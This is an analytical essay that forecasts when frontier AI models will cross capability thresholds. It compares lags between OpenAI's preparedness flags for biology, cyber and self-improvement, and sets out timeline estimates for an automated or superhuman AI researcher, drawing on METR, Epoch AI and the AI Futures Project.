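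Pretraining loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, that difference is about 19 months of progress.

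Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. During that period OpenAI issued its High warning for biology, which the loss alone would have given no reason to expect.

Even a perfect record of loss wouldn't be enough to locate the thresholds. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecaster could extend the loss trend to the end of 2027 and still not know whether a model at that point could run a research program.

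Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index accelerated at that time. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output while working on a problem, and that improving this skill can raise test scores even when loss barely changes. OpenAI might have relied mostly on those improvements until 2025 and mostly on pretraining in 2026, in which case overall progress could have been steady throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

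The break could also be a one-time recovery. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power it previously couldn't use well.

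Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, gives this some support. It also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. One would expect that pattern if OpenAI was catching up, but it doesn't rule out help from AI, since both companies seem to have sped up. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible because the test data are limited.

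### What could lengthen the gaps

Models still lack some abilities needed for full research automation, such as choosing good experiments and judging results, and feedback on these abilities is slow and expensive. Test scores may overstate how close models are to having them. METR warns that benchmarks for improving AI training algorithms often use problems unlike those at the frontier, so agents could do well on textbook versions without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already heavily optimized. If so, the final progress toward a research threshold could take much longer than we would predict from the scores.

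Some of the time between thresholds may also not shrink at all:

lag = distance ÷ speed + waiting time

Fixed waits, such as a laboratory study or a long training run, limit how much a lag shortens when progress speeds up. If 60 days of a 203-day lag are fixed and progress on everything else becomes twice as fast, the lag falls to 132 days instead of 102. If it becomes five times as fast, the lag falls to 89 days instead of 41. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a wait of this kind to their forecasting model, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better software. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lags get longer only if the waits grow, the thresholds are farther apart or progress slows down.

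Progress could slow down when reinforcement learning stops taking a larger share of computing power. Suppose a company's total training compute triples in a year while the share spent on reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 30-fold, or almost five doublings. Once the share stops rising, it grows only threefold a year, and the next 30-fold increase takes just over three years. If ability depends on the number of doublings, progress that took one year would then take about three.

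Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain their rate of scaling reinforcement learning for only one or two more years. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post from before 2026, argues that the recent acceleration in the length of tasks AI can complete might come from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale. If that catch-up ended soon, it would move the older, slower trend forward by less than a year in total.

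The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR's latest doubling time was about 110 days, even though the companies' own estimates put the limit between early 2026 and early 2027. Better pretraining at OpenAI might have hidden it. If so, progress will be more vulnerable to a slowdown once OpenAI uses up its backlog of pretraining improvements.

A speed-up can also lengthen a gap if it doesn't reach every domain. Suppose models would reach a hacking threshold in 12 months and a biology threshold in 18, a gap of six months. If the pace of progress doubled in both domains, models would reach the thresholds in six and nine months, and the gap would shrink to three. If only hacking sped up, the biology threshold would still be 18 months away and the gap would grow to 12.

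Some evidence suggests that speed-ups are uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of its four measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on unusual machine learning problems, fit a single straight line. Models get only five attempts at each of these problems and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that setup. The pattern at OpenAI's Critical tier looks similar, since GPT-6 Astra made large gains in hacking and small ones in biological design. Faster progress will therefore probably shorten the gaps between skills that models can practice entirely on computers, and lengthen the gaps between those skills and ones that depend on laboratory data.

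### Delays that developers choose

Developers can also slow progress themselves, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026 when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Because Critical safeguards apply during development, putting them in place can delay later models as well as the current one. More such delays seem likely as more domains reach Critical.

OpenAI has also suggested that companies agree on common limits for loss and other measures, and pass each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. This would deliberately lengthen gaps, but it might shorten later ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies would keep discovering better algorithms during a pause and could use them all as soon as it ended.

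For example, suppose thresholds are 200 days apart and there is a 100-day pause during which research continues at half its usual rate. The gap that includes the pause lasts 300 days. The company makes 50 days' worth of progress during the pause, so the next gap lasts only 150 days. Equal-gap extrapolation would predict 300 days, twice the actual length.

A limit on loss might not delay the self-improvement threshold much. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They support the proposal as it stands, but would favor it much more if it also limited the buildup of unused algorithmic progress.

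### The High-tier lags in doublings

The lag between warnings can lengthen even when progress speeds up. OpenAI's High flag for cyber came 203 days after its flag for biology, and its flag for self-improvement came 285 days after that. At a constant doubling time of 131 days, the first gap contains 1.55 doublings and the second contains 2.18. If growth was 50% faster during the second gap, that gap contains 3.26 doublings, 2.1 times as many as the first.

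The distances would be equal only if the doubling time had risen from 131 days to 184. METR's estimates show no slowdown of that size, although they are too imprecise to rule one out. Greater distance better explains most of the difference, but it doesn't help predict whether later lags will be longer or shorter.

A fair test of whether gaps shorten would measure the same capability gap twice, at different rates of progress. The closest comparison in OpenAI's record is the lag from biology to cyber, which was 166 days at Medium and 203 at High. It got slightly longer even though task length was growing at least as fast as before. But the High thresholds may be farther apart in capability than the Medium ones were, and the Medium lag began when reasoning models were new. There is no third measurement, because at Critical the order is reversed and the lag has not ended.

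### From High to Critical

We can also compare how long each domain takes to get from High to Critical. Cyber took 208 days, from 5 February to 1 September 2026. Biology had been at High for 507 days by 6 December and had not reached Critical. At 131 days per doubling, that is 1.6 doublings for cyber and at least 3.9 for biology.

Self-improvement reached High on 17 November 2026. If it takes as long as cyber did, it will reach Critical on 13 June 2027. If it takes at least as long as biology already has, it will get there no earlier than 7 April 2028. These dates show how much the answer depends on which domain one copies, and neither is a forecast. Changes in speed make the spread wider still:

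| Distance from High to Critical | Growth half as fast | Growth unchanged | Growth twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as cyber | January 2028 | June 2027 | March 2027 |
| At least as far as biology so far | August 2029 or later | April 2028 or later | July 2027 or later |

Self-improvement resembles cyber in that nearly all the work happens on computers, and biology in that many of the results take a long time to arrive. One route to Critical under OpenAI's definition is a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months, which has no equivalent in cyber. If "several months" means 12 weeks, OpenAI would have to reach that speed by 21 March 2027 to meet the June date, only four months after its first High flag. The other route, a superhuman research agent, involves no such wait.

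The precautionary flag for Critical cyber came 25 days before the firm one. Using the precautionary flag, the step took 183 days, and the equivalent date for self-improvement is 19 May 2027. The choice of flag affects this date much less than the choice of domain does.

### Models that include research feedback

Timeline models try to estimate the speed-up directly, instead of copying an earlier lag. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes some of the most detailed ones. In August 2026, its favorite simple method started from coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading AI companies. The method assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

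wait = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of two, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. At that target, a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Reaching it would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The forecasters also estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months from Anthropic's employee surveys, after adjusting for an unusually strong model, and this moves the date to November 2027. The surveys may overstate the uplift, but that would make the doubling time wrong only if the overstatement were growing.

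In the group's full forecasts, the median arrival date for this "automated coder" was November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

By November, all of them expected a harder milestone to arrive sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The milestone is close to the research agent in OpenAI's definition of Critical, and it doesn't require research to have sped up already.

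Most of the change came from METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues estimate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which requires making each researcher much more than 1.7 times as productive. In a simple model where speed equals labor to the power a, a 1.7-fold speed-up needs about twice the labor if a is 0.7 and about six times the labor if a is 0.3.

The next table lists their results for different methods alongside the other dates. "Research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's target for an automated AI researcher in October 2025, and the company repeated it in its September 2026 report on research acceleration. The last row is from METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, and describes a model Kwa published in February 2026.

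| Basis | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 (median) |
| Cyber's step from High to Critical | Critical self-improvement | June 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste | Superhuman AI researcher | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Superhuman AI researcher | Late 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
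| Biology's wait at High so far | Critical self-improvement | April 2028 or later |
| Trend in self-reported labor uplift | Superhuman AI researcher | Mid-2028 |
| Kwa's eight-parameter model | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 |

The rows describe different events and several rely on the same evidence, so agreement between them means less than it seems to. If METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is too high, the February 2027 date loses its basis, and the estimates based on growth in research taste would probably move later as well.

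METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up may be too high. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that their model was wrong and look for ways to fix it. But an unlikely result can also mean that the measurement was off, and METR's range goes down to 1.1. When the forecasters also require the model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, its predicted dates get later.

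The group's forecasts have been unstable all year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, and by August it was November 2027. The two revisions brought the forecast forward by about two years in less than eight months. They were based on real evidence, including the longer task lengths measured by METR and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6. Still, a forecast that changes this quickly can't settle whether Critical self-improvement is six or 16 months away.

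The group's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or greatly slow frontier development, because they think no company is on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If companies did so, the threshold could arrive years after 2027 even if the forecasters are right about how fast AI can improve itself.
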